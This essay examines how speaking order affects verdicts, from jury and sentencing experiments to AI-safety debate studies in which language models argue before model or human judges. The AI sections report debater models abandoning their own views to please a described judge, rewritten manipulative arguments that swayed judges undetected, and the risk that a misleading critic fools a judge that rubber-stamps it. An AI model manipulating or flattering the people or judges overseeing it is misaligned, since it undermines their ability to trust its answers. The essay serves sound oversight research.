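Engel and colleagues came closer to isolating recency by changing only the order of the evidence. Their mock jurors decided whether an employee had stolen money from a company safe. The evidence against him included an eyewitness and the fact that few people knew the access code. In his favour, someone had seen him shortly after the theft in a place that was hard to reach in that time. The jurors read each item on a screen and could not go back to it.

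The first experiment, with 221 participants, compared giving all the incriminating evidence before the evidence for the defendant with mixing the two. Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022), which covers the published version of the research, gives conviction rates of 32% when the defendant's evidence came last and 40% when the evidence was mixed. That difference was not statistically significant, but jurors who read the defendant's evidence last did think he was significantly less likely to be guilty.

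The second experiment had 332 participants and added the reverse order. Engel and colleagues asked about half of them for a provisional verdict after half of the evidence. Their statistical model gives these estimates for that group:

| Order of evidence | Leaning towards guilty halfway | Final estimate of the probability of guilt | Final guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the defendant, then for him | 61% | 53% | 33% |
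| Mixed | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| For the defendant, then against him | 12% | 64% | 58% |

At the halfway point, most jurors who had read only incriminating evidence leaned towards conviction, yet 67% of them finally acquitted. Almost all of those who had read only exculpatory evidence leaned towards acquittal, yet 58% convicted. If we count the side whose evidence came last as the last speaker, it won an average of about 62% of the verdicts in these two one-sided orders, a last-speaker advantage of roughly 12 percentage points.

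The belief-adjustment model can reproduce the jurors' final probability estimates. Starting from 0.5, it gives 53% and 64% if the case against the defendant has a strength of about 0.43 and the case for him about 0.25. This does not test the model, since two adjustable strengths can usually fit two results, but it illustrates how a stronger case can keep the estimate on its side of 50% in both orders. The case against the defendant needed a strength of only 0.34 to do so when it came first.

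However, jurors could convict only if guilt was proved beyond reasonable doubt, so a belief well above 50% was not enough. Because of this standard, an 11-point difference in probability became a 25-point difference in verdicts. Engel and colleagues calculated that the evidence made guilt more than 99.9% likely, but most jurors would not have been that sure.

Engel and colleagues expected that giving a provisional verdict would commit jurors to their first impression. Giving one did not change the order effect, and the jurors seemed to correct for having seen only one side. They still rated evidence that supported their eventual verdict as more convincing than they had rated the same kind of evidence in an unrelated story. The shift averaged about 5% of the rating scale and was no larger in one order than in another.

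Discussion among jurors doesn't necessarily remove the recency effect. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports on a live mock trial in which some jurors could discuss the case before they had heard all the evidence. For those jurors, the evidence presented after the discussion had relatively more influence on the verdict.

### When the first demand shapes the last

German courts give the defendant the last word, but research on sentencing suggests that speaking last could hurt him. The prosecutor demands a sentence, the defence lawyer then recommends one, and the judge decides on the prison term. A number heard early can act as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards it even when it is irrelevant.

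For *The Last Word in Court* (2005), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack prepared a rape case with legal experts. Participants playing the defence lawyer read the case and a prosecutor's demand of either 12 or 34 months. They recommended longer sentences after the higher demand, although their job was to oppose it. None said they had tried to adapt to the prosecutor, and several said their strategy was to ask for the shortest possible sentence or an acquittal.

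The researchers then gave each of these recommendations, with the demand that had prompted it, to a second participant, a judge or prosecutor who played the trial judge. The judges also imposed longer sentences after the higher demand. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reports that most of the effect came through the defence lawyer's recommendation. The defence had the last word but used it to suggest a number that the prosecutor had influenced. Experienced criminal judges were affected as much as others, though they felt more certain of their decisions.

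The prosecutor always spoke first in those experiments, so they couldn't show how the defence would have done if it had spoken first. In a later study with Viola Rost, Englich kept both demands the same but reversed their order, and judges gave shorter sentences when the defence spoke first. In a further study, which used a shoplifting case, the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months and the defence demanded one. The prosecutor's demand affected the sentence only when it came first.

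In another version of the shoplifting case, the defence presented either its three strongest arguments or its three weakest. Participants could tell which arguments were strong, but their strength had no detectable effect on the sentence. A debate judge who behaves this way may recognise a better argument without changing his verdict.

The order effect did not survive a larger test. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, gave 475 German law students a detailed manslaughter case and registered their predictions in advance. They varied the two demands and which side made its demand first. The average sentences, in months, were:

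| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Sentence, prosecution first | Sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Both demands influenced the sentence, but the order made almost no difference. The gap between the two orders averages about a fifth of a month across the three rows. Individual sentences varied so much that a small effect could have gone unnoticed, though one larger than about five months would probably have shown up.

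The sentence rose by about 0.29 months for each month added to the prosecution's demand, and by about 0.37 months for each month added to the defence's. Sentences also varied more when the demands were further apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus take this wider variation to mean that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, instead of each student settling on a number in between.

Their study doesn't rule out the indirect effect that Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found, because the experimenters chose the defence demands. Suppose a prosecutor asks for ten more months, and this leads the defence lawyer to recommend five more than he otherwise would have. By Imhoff and Nickolaus's estimates, the sentence would rise by 2.9 months directly and by another 1.8 through the defence's recommendation. The first speaker would have this extra influence even if the judge weighed both demands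 without regard to order. Imhoff and Nickolaus doubt that prepared, experienced lawyers would be so easily swayed.

The students could also turn back to earlier pages, while Engel and colleagues' jurors could not. Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that this may have weakened any order effect, but point out that German judges take notes and have both demands in front of them when they decide. A judge with a full debate transcript is in a similar position. Being able to look back may help explain why Engel and colleagues found a recency effect and Imhoff and Nickolaus did not, though the jurors were also deciding guilt and the students the length of a sentence.

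Englich suggested that defendants might do better if their lawyers spoke first, while Engel and colleagues concluded that the defendant should speak last. Neither recommendation is a safe general rule for debates. Going later may help even in contests where nobody argues. *Save the last dance for me* (2005) found that later performers received higher ratings in the Eurovision Song Contest and in figure skating championships, whether judges gave their marks after each performance or at the end.

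### Who closes in court

Who speaks last in a criminal trial depends on the country. In US federal trials, the prosecution makes the first closing argument, the defence responds, and the prosecution replies. In Germany, the defence may speak again if the prosecution answers its closing speech, and the defendant always has the final word.

The usual reason for letting the prosecution speak last is that it has to prove its case. In 1967, California's Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to hearings on the death penalty. Since neither side had to prove that a particular penalty was right, the court let the defence speak last. Other American states have used different rules. Minnesota once gave the defendant the last argument in every trial, and Florida long gave it to defendants who called no witnesses other than themselves.

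A burden of proof works like the head start that Irving and colleagues suggested for the side with the worse speaking position. In the belief-adjustment model, if both cases have a strength of 0.5, a supporter who speaks last raises the judge's belief to 0.625. A judge who required more than 0.625 would cancel this advantage. But if both cases have a strength of 0.25, the supporter raises the belief to only 0.53, and the same threshold would be too strict. The right threshold depends on how strong the cases are, which the judge doesn't know in advance.

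A formal model of trials gives another reason to expect the closing side to benefit, even when the judge has no recency bias. In *The order of presentation in trials*, D'Agostino and Seidmann (2022) assume that witnesses can't lie and that both sides can call the same ones. They prove that a litigant may prefer to present second but never prefers to present first. Letting a litigant choose the order after seeing which witnesses are available helps neither that litigant nor the judge.

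The benefit of speaking last is hard to measure from court records. Prosecutors drop many weak cases, and defendants often plead guilty when the evidence is strong, so trials are not a random sample of accusations. In civil disputes, the parties may settle if they agree on who would win. If both sides know that speaking last helps plaintiffs, defendants will offer more to settle, and the cases that go to trial may show no sign of the advantage.

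In the US federal courts of appeals, the appellant, who is challenging the earlier decision, files the last brief and speaks last at oral argument. Courts generally refuse to consider arguments that first appear in that brief. The petitioner also has the last word in the US Supreme Court. Yet most appellants in the courts of appeals lose, while the Supreme Court reverses more of the decisions it reviews than it upholds.

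The difference comes largely from which cases reach each court. A losing party usually has the right to one appeal, even with a weak case, and appeal judges defer to the trial court on many questions of fact. They may also let a decision stand if an error did not affect the outcome. The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, and the justices have less reason to take a case if they are content with the lower court's decision.

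A low win rate therefore doesn't show that speaking last doesn't help. Suppose appellants would win 6% of appeals if they spoke first and 12% if they spoke last. Speaking last would double their chances, but the records would show only that 88% of the parties who spoke last had lost. To measure the effect, a court would have to assign the speaking order at random.

### Who closes in debating tournaments

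Debating tournaments avoid some of these problems. They usually assign sides and have each team argue both over the course of a tournament, so the better debaters don't all end up on one side. The formats also try to offset the advantage of closing:

| Format | Opens | Closes | What the other side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| American policy debate | Affirmative | Affirmative | Two speeches in a row before the affirmative's first rebuttal |
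| Lincoln-Douglas | Affirmative | Affirmative | A six-minute final speech, against three minutes for the affirmative |
| American parliamentary debate | Government | Government | Two speeches in a row before the government's closing speech |
| World Universities | Government | Opposition | Protection from new arguments in the closing speech |

In Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-against-one format, each side speaks for 13 minutes in total. The affirmative speaks first and last, in speeches of six, four and three minutes, and the negative speaks in between, for seven minutes and then six. The affirmative must therefore answer a seven-minute speech in four minutes and a six-minute speech in three. If the affirmative leaves an argument unanswered, the judge may treat it as conceded.

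Since the affirmative always opens and closes, its win rate combines the effects of speaking first, speaking last and the speech lengths. It also depends on how easy the resolution is to defend and on what judges expect the affirmative to prove. Even if affirmatives won half of their debates, the last word could raise their win rate by ten percentage points while their short speeches lowered it by the same amount. Averaging over many topics would reduce the influence of any one resolution but would not separate the format's effects from one another.

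Public Forum, another American format, comes closer to separating the effect of speaking last from the effect of the side a team argues. The winner of a coin toss chooses either a side or a speaking position, and the loser gets the remaining choice, so the same side can speak last in one debate and first in the next. The teams' choices are not random, since a team may choose to speak last because it has prepared well for a reply. But the coin toss is random, so comparing the win rates of teams that won and lost it would show how much choosing first is worth, though not how much of that value comes from speaking last and how much from choosing the easier side.

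Even a tournament that assigned sides and speaking order at random could not show whether debate leads judges to the truth, because resolutions about policy or values have no agreed correct answer. It would only measure how often the last speaker wins.

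## Experiments on speaking order in AI debates

Researchers can avoid this problem in AI debates by choosing questions with known answers, assigning the sides, and rerunning a debate with the other side opening. Few experiments have done all of this, and their results conflict.

### A model judge that favoured the second debater

Carro and colleagues found that the last speaker had a clear advantage. They used 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a struggling student. Four models debated each other on every question: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. In the sequential debates, each debater made three speeches of about 200 words.

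Each pair of models debated every question twice, with a different model opening each time, which gives 290 debates per pair. If the judge had no preference for either position, the second debater would win between 128 and 162 of them about 95% of the time. In five of the six pairs, the second debater won many more than 162. In the sixth, o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second debater also won more than half, but the difference could have been chance. o3 was much the stronger debater in that pair, winning 76% of the time, which may have left less room for speaking order to matter.

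The questions in these debates have no agreed right answers, so nobody can calculate the judges' accuracy. The way the debaters got their sides also makes the last speaker's win rate hard to interpret.

The model that opened each debate chose which side to argue. Carro and colleagues first gave it a description of the judge, designed to conflict with the model's own views. One description was of a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. The models often abandoned their own position to suit this judge. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, which actually judged the debates, never received the description and was told to be objective.

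The second debater had to argue for whichever side was left. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared the moral views that the opening models had abandoned, the second debater often had the side the judge already preferred. The judge did have strong preferences, choosing the same side in an average of 85.9% of the 12 sequential debates on each question, even though the debaters and speaking order varied.

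A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the judge chooses its preferred side 85.9% of the time, regardless of who speaks last, and the opening model picks the other side in 70% of debates. The second debater then wins

0.7 × 0.859 + 0.3 × 0.141 = 64%

of debates without any order effect. Even if the opening model picked the wrong side only 59% of the time, the second debater would win about 164 debates out of 290, which is enough to look like a real advantage.

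Some of the debates avoid this problem. If the two models choose opposite sides when they open, each model defends the same answer in both debates, and only the order changes. If they choose the same side, the second speaker defends the other side in both debates, so the effect of order can't be separated from the effect of side. Analysing only the questions on which the models chose opposite sides would show how much speaking second helped. Until someone does this, the experiment is some evidence of a last-speaker advantage but a poor guide to its size.

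### People who favoured the first speaker

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* found the opposite pattern in debates with known answers. Each of 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The two sides took turns describing the case, arguing for their accusation and giving a rebuttal, which could not contain new evidence. Participants earned a small bonus for the right answer.

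They were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In some debates, the researchers had given one side a manipulative style of argument, but the order effect was larger in the debates without it. Six AI models also judged the four unmanipulated debates, and they leaned the other way:

| Judges | Debates | *a*: correct side speaks second | *b*: correct side speaks first | Judge accuracy | Last speaker's win rate |
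|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 369 people | All | 41% | 63% | 52% | 39% |
| 72 of these people | Unmanipulated | 32% | 75% | 53.5% | 28.5% |
| Six AI models | Unmanipulated | 67% | 42% | 54% | 63% |

The models chose the second speaker in 15 of only 24 verdicts, which could easily be chance. Still, they differed from the human judges, which is a reason to be wary of using model judges to estimate how people will respond to speaking order.

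In the debates described in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the second speaker had less of an advantage than in an ordinary sequential debate. The prompts told the models to write their main arguments without answering each other. Each rebuttal then responded to a fixed outline of the opponent's case, so the second side spoke last but couldn't adapt to what the first had just written. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people weigh what they read first than about the value of a last reply.

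A more serious limitation is that the speaking order varied across stories but not within them. In two stories the culprit's accuser always spoke first, and in the other two always second. If the first two stories were easier to judge, the results would look like an order effect.

The reported probability of seeing such a large difference by chance is below one in a thousand, but that calculation treats the verdicts as independent, and they came from only four stories. If order had no effect and the stories differed only in difficulty, there would still be a one in six chance that the culprit's accuser spoke first in both of the two easiest stories.

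The stories come from a website where readers vote on who is guilty, so the votes give a rough indication of how hard the stories are. The table compares the percentage of votes for the two suspects that went to the culprit with the accuracy of the 242 debate judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | Culprit's accuser speaks | Culprit's share of readers' guilty votes | Debate judges who were right |
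|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 84% | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 53% | 66% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 58% | 29% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 86% | 51% |

Website readers scored an average of 72% on the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke second and 68% on the others. Debate judges averaged 40% on those two stories and 69% on the others, so the stories' difficulty is less likely to explain the whole effect.

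But even an easy story can be hard to debate. The thief in *The Missing Briefcase* is one of four railway porters, and the detective identifies him mostly by ruling out the other three. One was too young, one was clumsy, and one forgot a passenger's name. A debater accusing the right porter therefore has little direct evidence to offer, whoever speaks first. Running each story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the story, and would need only four more unmanipulated debates.

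### How much rhetoric matters beside speaking order

The detective experiment mainly tested whether a manipulative style could sway human judges. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways: returning repeatedly to facts from its opening, using professional jargon, relying on logical fallacies, or adding words and supporting detail. They rewrote the correct side's speeches as often as the incorrect side's.

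On average, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was precise enough to establish an effect on its own. The researchers had kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of the six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so the result applies to tactics that had already worked on a model rather than to rhetoric in general.

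Speaking first added about 11 points on the same scale, though that estimate includes any difference between the stories. The two effects seem to be additive. The manipulated side won 67% of debates when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

Judges were bad at noticing the manipulation. About 55% reported bias in the manipulated debates, compared with 49% in the unmanipulated ones. Only 30% could say which side had been manipulated. These judges chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit, because that side was right half the time.

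In *The Diamond Necklace*, 29 of the 34 judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. The culprit's high heels could leave marks in the carpet, while the innocent colonel only had coat pockets large enough to hide a necklace. In the quarterback story, however, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Telling judges what to look for may therefore help only if someone already knows which clues matter.

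### Why equal accuracy can hide an order effect

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared sequential and simultaneous debates, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and several models as judges. They found no significant difference in judge accuracy and concluded that any advantage the second debater had was unimportant.

The second debater could still have had an advantage despite this result. An order effect can disappear from the average because it helps the correct side in half of the debates and hurts it in the other half. In the earlier example, the correct side wins 90% of debates when it speaks last and 60% when it speaks first, so accuracy is 75%. Simultaneous debates, which have no last speaker, could be just as accurate.

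Their conclusion is reasonable if only average accuracy matters, but a supervisor who wants to rely on a single verdict also needs to know the last speaker's win rate. Kenton and colleagues recorded a related measure, the average position of the answer the judge chose. An average of 1.5 means the judge chose the first and second answers equally often, while 1.65 would mean it chose the second 65% of the time. Many of their judges departed from 1.5, showing the position bias mentioned earlier, although the main experiments used simultaneous debates.

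Model judges have other biases that could be mistaken for an order effect. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo preferred lengthy arguments to shorter, more truthful ones. In a sequential debate, the second debater has more to answer and may write more, so a judge that favours long speeches could seem to favour the last speaker. Word limits reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues asked for no more than about 200 words per speech, and Kenton and colleagues for no more than 150.

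### When the speakers can change their minds

In some AI debates, several models discuss a question, revise their answers and settle it by a vote, without a judge. Xu, Hooi and Qiao tested speaking order in this format in *When Order Matters* (2026), using 798 multiple-choice questions and ten combinations of models. Each group had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer.

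The stronger model had more influence on the group's answer when it spoke first. On questions where the stronger and weaker models had disagreed before the discussion and the group ended up with one of their two answers, the group chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first, but only 58.8% if it spoke last. Accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%. Both figures are above the 62.3% that the stronger model scored alone.

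Only the first speaker answers before seeing anyone else's view, and the others may then move towards that answer. When the stronger model spoke last, it also faced two earlier answers from copies of the same model, so the effect may partly reflect majority pressure. Prompting the stronger model to be less agreeable recovered some of its lost influence. Its share of the disputed questions rose to 68.4%, and group accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points.

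This kind of influence should matter much less when debaters are assigned sides and may not adopt the opponent's answer. It would matter if the debaters could choose their answers in turn, as they can in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, because the second might agree with the first.

The first speaker's influence can fade during a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant, all played by language models. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the participants' early attitudes leaned towards the party of whichever partisan spoke first. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were usually about the same whether a partisan or the neutral participant had opened.

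Even the direction of the effect can depend on how the models exchange views. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which models wrote their views independently and other models then read them in different orders. Views placed later had more influence. Only the reading order varied, whereas in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, earlier speakers could also shape what later ones wrote.

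### What simultaneous speeches can fix

When debaters write simultaneously, neither gets an extra reply, but the judge still has to read one side before the other. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, Alice's speech always appeared above Bob's, even when they wrote at the same time. A judge who gives too much weight to the last speech he reads would still favour Bob.

The rules that Barnes and colleagues used at OpenAI in 2019 did more to treat the two sides equally than a single round of simultaneous speeches does, because they also let each debater object to the other's argument. But the rules don't determine which argument the judge reads first, so researchers still have to vary the reading order.

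In their simultaneous debates, Carro and colleagues showed the judge the same speeches in both orders. Each model also argued for both answers, so a model couldn't gain by always having the easier side.

Researchers can't reshuffle the speeches in a sequential debate, because the second speech answers the first. To change the order, they have to rerun the debate with the other side opening, while keeping each debater on the same answer.

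Rerunning a debate with the speaking order reversed produces new speeches, and some will be better or worse by chance. A changed verdict in one pair of debates is therefore weak evidence that order matters. Researchers can estimate this random variation by also rerunning debates in their original order. If verdicts change in 20% of those reruns and in 40% of the reversed ones, speaking order probably accounts for much of the difference.

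Researchers could separate the effect of reading order from that of the extra reply by using the same questions and debaters in simultaneous debates and swapping only the order on the page. If the swap makes no difference but reversing the speaking order in sequential debates does, the extra reply is the likely cause.

### Judging both orders

A supervisor can reverse the order and accept an answer only if it wins both times. Suppose again that the correct side wins 90% of debates when last and 60% when first, and that the two verdicts are independent. There are four possible results:

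| Verdicts | Calculation | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer wins both | 0.9 × 0.6 | 54% |
| Wrong answer wins both | 0.1 × 0.4 | 4% |
| Last speaker wins both | 0.9 × 0.4 | 36% |
| First speaker wins both | 0.1 × 0.6 | 6% |

The same answer wins both debates on 58% of questions, and that answer is correct about 93% of the time (54/58). On the other 42%, each answer wins once, so the verdicts don't favor either. If the supervisor decides these questions by coin toss, overall accuracy is 54% + 21% = 75%, the same as after a single debate in random order.

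Judging twice therefore improves accuracy only if the supervisor can leave some questions undecided or investigate them in another way. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this calculation. When they ran debates in both orders and averaged the results, accuracy didn't change significantly, although it varied a little less. They concluded that placing the answers at random was enough, without a second judgment. That works well for measuring average accuracy, but it doesn't help a supervisor identify which verdicts to trust.

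In training, the supervisor could reward debaters only when the two verdicts agree. On those questions, a debater would win 93% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 7% when arguing for the wrong one. That gap is 86 percentage points, compared with 50 for a single verdict. But debaters would get no reward on the 42% of questions where the verdicts disagree, which may include the hardest ones.

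Assuming independence is optimistic, because a judge who already favours one answer may choose it in both orders, as Claude 3.5 Haiku often seems to have done. Suppose the correct side still wins 90% of debates when speaking last and 60% when speaking first, but whenever it wins a question speaking first, it also wins that question speaking last. The verdicts then agree on 70% of questions, and the agreed answer is correct only 86% of the time. Using different judges for the two debates would help if they don't share the same preferences.

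Agreement between judges is very weak evidence that a verdict is correct if the judges are often wrong. In the detective experiment, the correct side won 41% of the time when it spoke second and 63% when it spoke first. If these figures reflected order alone and the verdicts were independent, two judges who read the debate in opposite orders would agree on 48% of cases, and their shared answer would be right in only 54% of those.

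The undecided questions are still useful for measuring the judge's bias. In the example with 90% and 60%, the last speaker wins both debates on 36% of questions and the first speaker on 6%. The last-speaker advantage is half the difference, or 15 percentage points. A supervisor can calculate this without knowing the correct answers, so the method works even on questions that nobody can check.

If researchers do know the correct answers, they have to balance the order before reporting accuracy. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* always put the correct answer first when it used only one order. The judge in the example would score 60% in such a test instead of 75%. The paper recommended presenting each question twice with the order swapped, which corrects for the effect of order.

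### Hiding who answered first

As Demski feared, a judge might also trust an answer because he knows which debater chose first. Listing the two answers in random order, without saying who chose first, removes this clue.

Speaking order is much harder to hide in a written debate than in the pixels of Irving and colleagues' digit game, because written replies quote and answer what came before. A supervisor could ask another model to rewrite the debate as a list of claims and objections, but that model might leave out a crucial qualification or make one side's case sound stronger.

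The names of the sides can also influence a judge. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), which uses debates between language models to identify fake news, tests this separately from speaking order. Using 100 real and 100 fake news items, it changes the order in one experiment and the side labels in another. It counts a verdict as strongly consistent if the judge's score changes by no more than five points on a 35-point scale. A change that small could still reverse a close decision, so it would help to also count how often the winner changes.

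## Experiments on whether debate makes judges more accurate

A judge who favours one speaking position may still be more accurate with a debate than without one. Being right after 75% of debates is an improvement only if the judge would have been right less often alone. Researchers therefore compare judges' accuracy after debate with their accuracy unaided or after consultancy.

### Early results and hidden texts

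In the first experiments with people, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a passage more accurately, whether the debates had one turn of argument or two. The following year, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate about passages that the judge could not read, and judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

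Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Model judges were right 48% of the time unaided and 76% after a debate. For human judges, the figures were 60% and 88%.

In both successful experiments, the debaters could quote from a text the judge had never seen. A judge who reads the decisive sentence may get the answer right even if he is bad at weighing arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from debaters finding evidence rather than from judges weighing it better.

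Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 by adding mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could. Judges were clearly more accurate with debate than on their own mainly when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, debate still tended to beat consultancy, but beating consultancy is easier, for reasons discussed below.

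A supervisor may face either situation. An AI system that has read a thousand documents can quote the relevant one. If the system has written a program, the supervisor can already see every line but has trouble telling whether the program works.

### Checking an answer the judge can see

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines the case where nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, writes a computer program or solves a visual puzzle. The same model then acts as a critic, saying whether it agrees with the solution and arguing for its view. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Since the critic may agree with the proposer, this is less adversarial than a debate where the two sides always defend opposing answers.

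The researchers compared this with a consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test that requires the solver to work out a rule from examples and produce exactly the right grid.

When most solutions are right, a judge that approves everything can look accurate, so the researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores. The first combines the share of approved solutions that were right with the share of right solutions that were approved. The second does the same for rejected solutions and wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that approves them all is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

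*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds mathematics problems and reports scores for four formats. In the first, the judge sees only the proposer's solution. In the third, it also sees the critic's opening statement but no rebuttals.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
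| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
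| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both sets of puzzles, both tasks with the larger Qwen pair, and gpt-oss on mathematics.

In the comments on the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to the use of macro-F1. The score tends to be higher when a judge divides its verdicts more evenly, and judges approve more solutions after a consultancy, so debate could score higher even if the judge were guessing in both formats. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code. A judge that guessed, but approved as many solutions as the real one did, would score 0.498 after debates and 0.487 after consultancies. That 1.1-point difference is far too small to explain the actual gap of 14 points.

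They also reported plain accuracy, which debate raised by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the five successful rows. The improvement therefore holds on both measures but looks smaller on this one.

In the code and puzzle debates, judges improved mostly by rejecting more wrong solutions. Judges in the three successful pairs approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions after a debate than after a consultancy, and rejected about as many right ones. A critic could point to an input that made the program fail, whereas a proposer defending its own work mostly made the judge more likely to approve it.

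Errors in the answer key can distort these comparisons. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges appeared to approve 90% of the wrong programs after debate, against 30% when they saw the program alone. The researchers traced this to faulty tests. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and the last. For 1 to 10 January, the correct series has ten entries, but a program had to return nine to pass the test. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge's approval was counted as a mistake. An automated review later found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks.

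### What the critic and the judge each have to do

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that debate helps a judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

In every pair in the original study, including those that gained nothing, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage is not enough on its own. In the two unsuccessful pairs on code, the critic recognised correct solutions about as well as the judge did when it saw the solution alone, so the judge had little to learn from the critic.

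To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers reviewed the explanations judges gave for their correct verdicts. In the three successful pairs, judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 78% of the reviewed cases in every format. With a critic, the gpt-oss judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. It worked through the problem itself in only 16% to 31% of cases, compared with 67% to 82% without a critic.

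Both conditions held in all three successful pairs, and neither held in the two unsuccessful ones. Five such pairs can't show whether one condition alone would be enough, and the researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis.

Checking also may not have made the judges independent. For the larger Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, although it was instructed to treat both sides critically. Some of the fall would happen even with an independent judge, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But in the successful pairs, the judges' scores after seeing the critic were within three points of the critic's own, so a supervisor could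 have used the critic's opinion directly with very little loss.

This would be a serious weakness if a critic wanted to mislead. The judge protects against a bad critic only when it notices the critic's mistakes. Each judge also came from the same model family as its debaters, and a commenter suggested that they may share blind spots.

### Removing the rebuttals

The last two columns of the table differ only in whether the debaters made rebuttals. On code and puzzles, the three successful pairs scored about the same with or without rebuttals, and their judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

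If the judges had believed whatever they read last, adding rebuttals should have changed many verdicts, but it changed at most 6%. This is fairly good evidence that the closing speeches did not decide these debates. The judge always read the critic's rebuttal second, but the debaters wrote their rebuttals simultaneously, so the result doesn't measure the advantage of speaking last in a sequential debate.

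The researchers looked at a sample of code debates in which both debaters were correct, but the judge went from the right verdict after the critic's opening to the wrong one after the rebuttals. In these cases, the judge tended to invent its own counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and use it to overrule both debaters. The errors came from the judge's attempt to check the solution, not from the influence of the last speech.

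Removing the rebuttals still leaves one side speaking last. The proposer presents a solution, the critic responds, and the judge decides before the proposer can answer. Judges still did well with the critic's statement, which has a depth of zero, because the critic was usually right and could agree with a good solution.

But a critic that has to oppose every solution would attack the correct ones too, and the judge would have to assess each attack without hearing a defence. The result supports asking for one independent critique, which takes less computation than a full debate, when the critic has no reason to mislead. It doesn't show that the defender's reply is unnecessary when the attacker is trying to win. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also leaves open whether rebuttals are useful in training, where a debater might learn from defending its claims.

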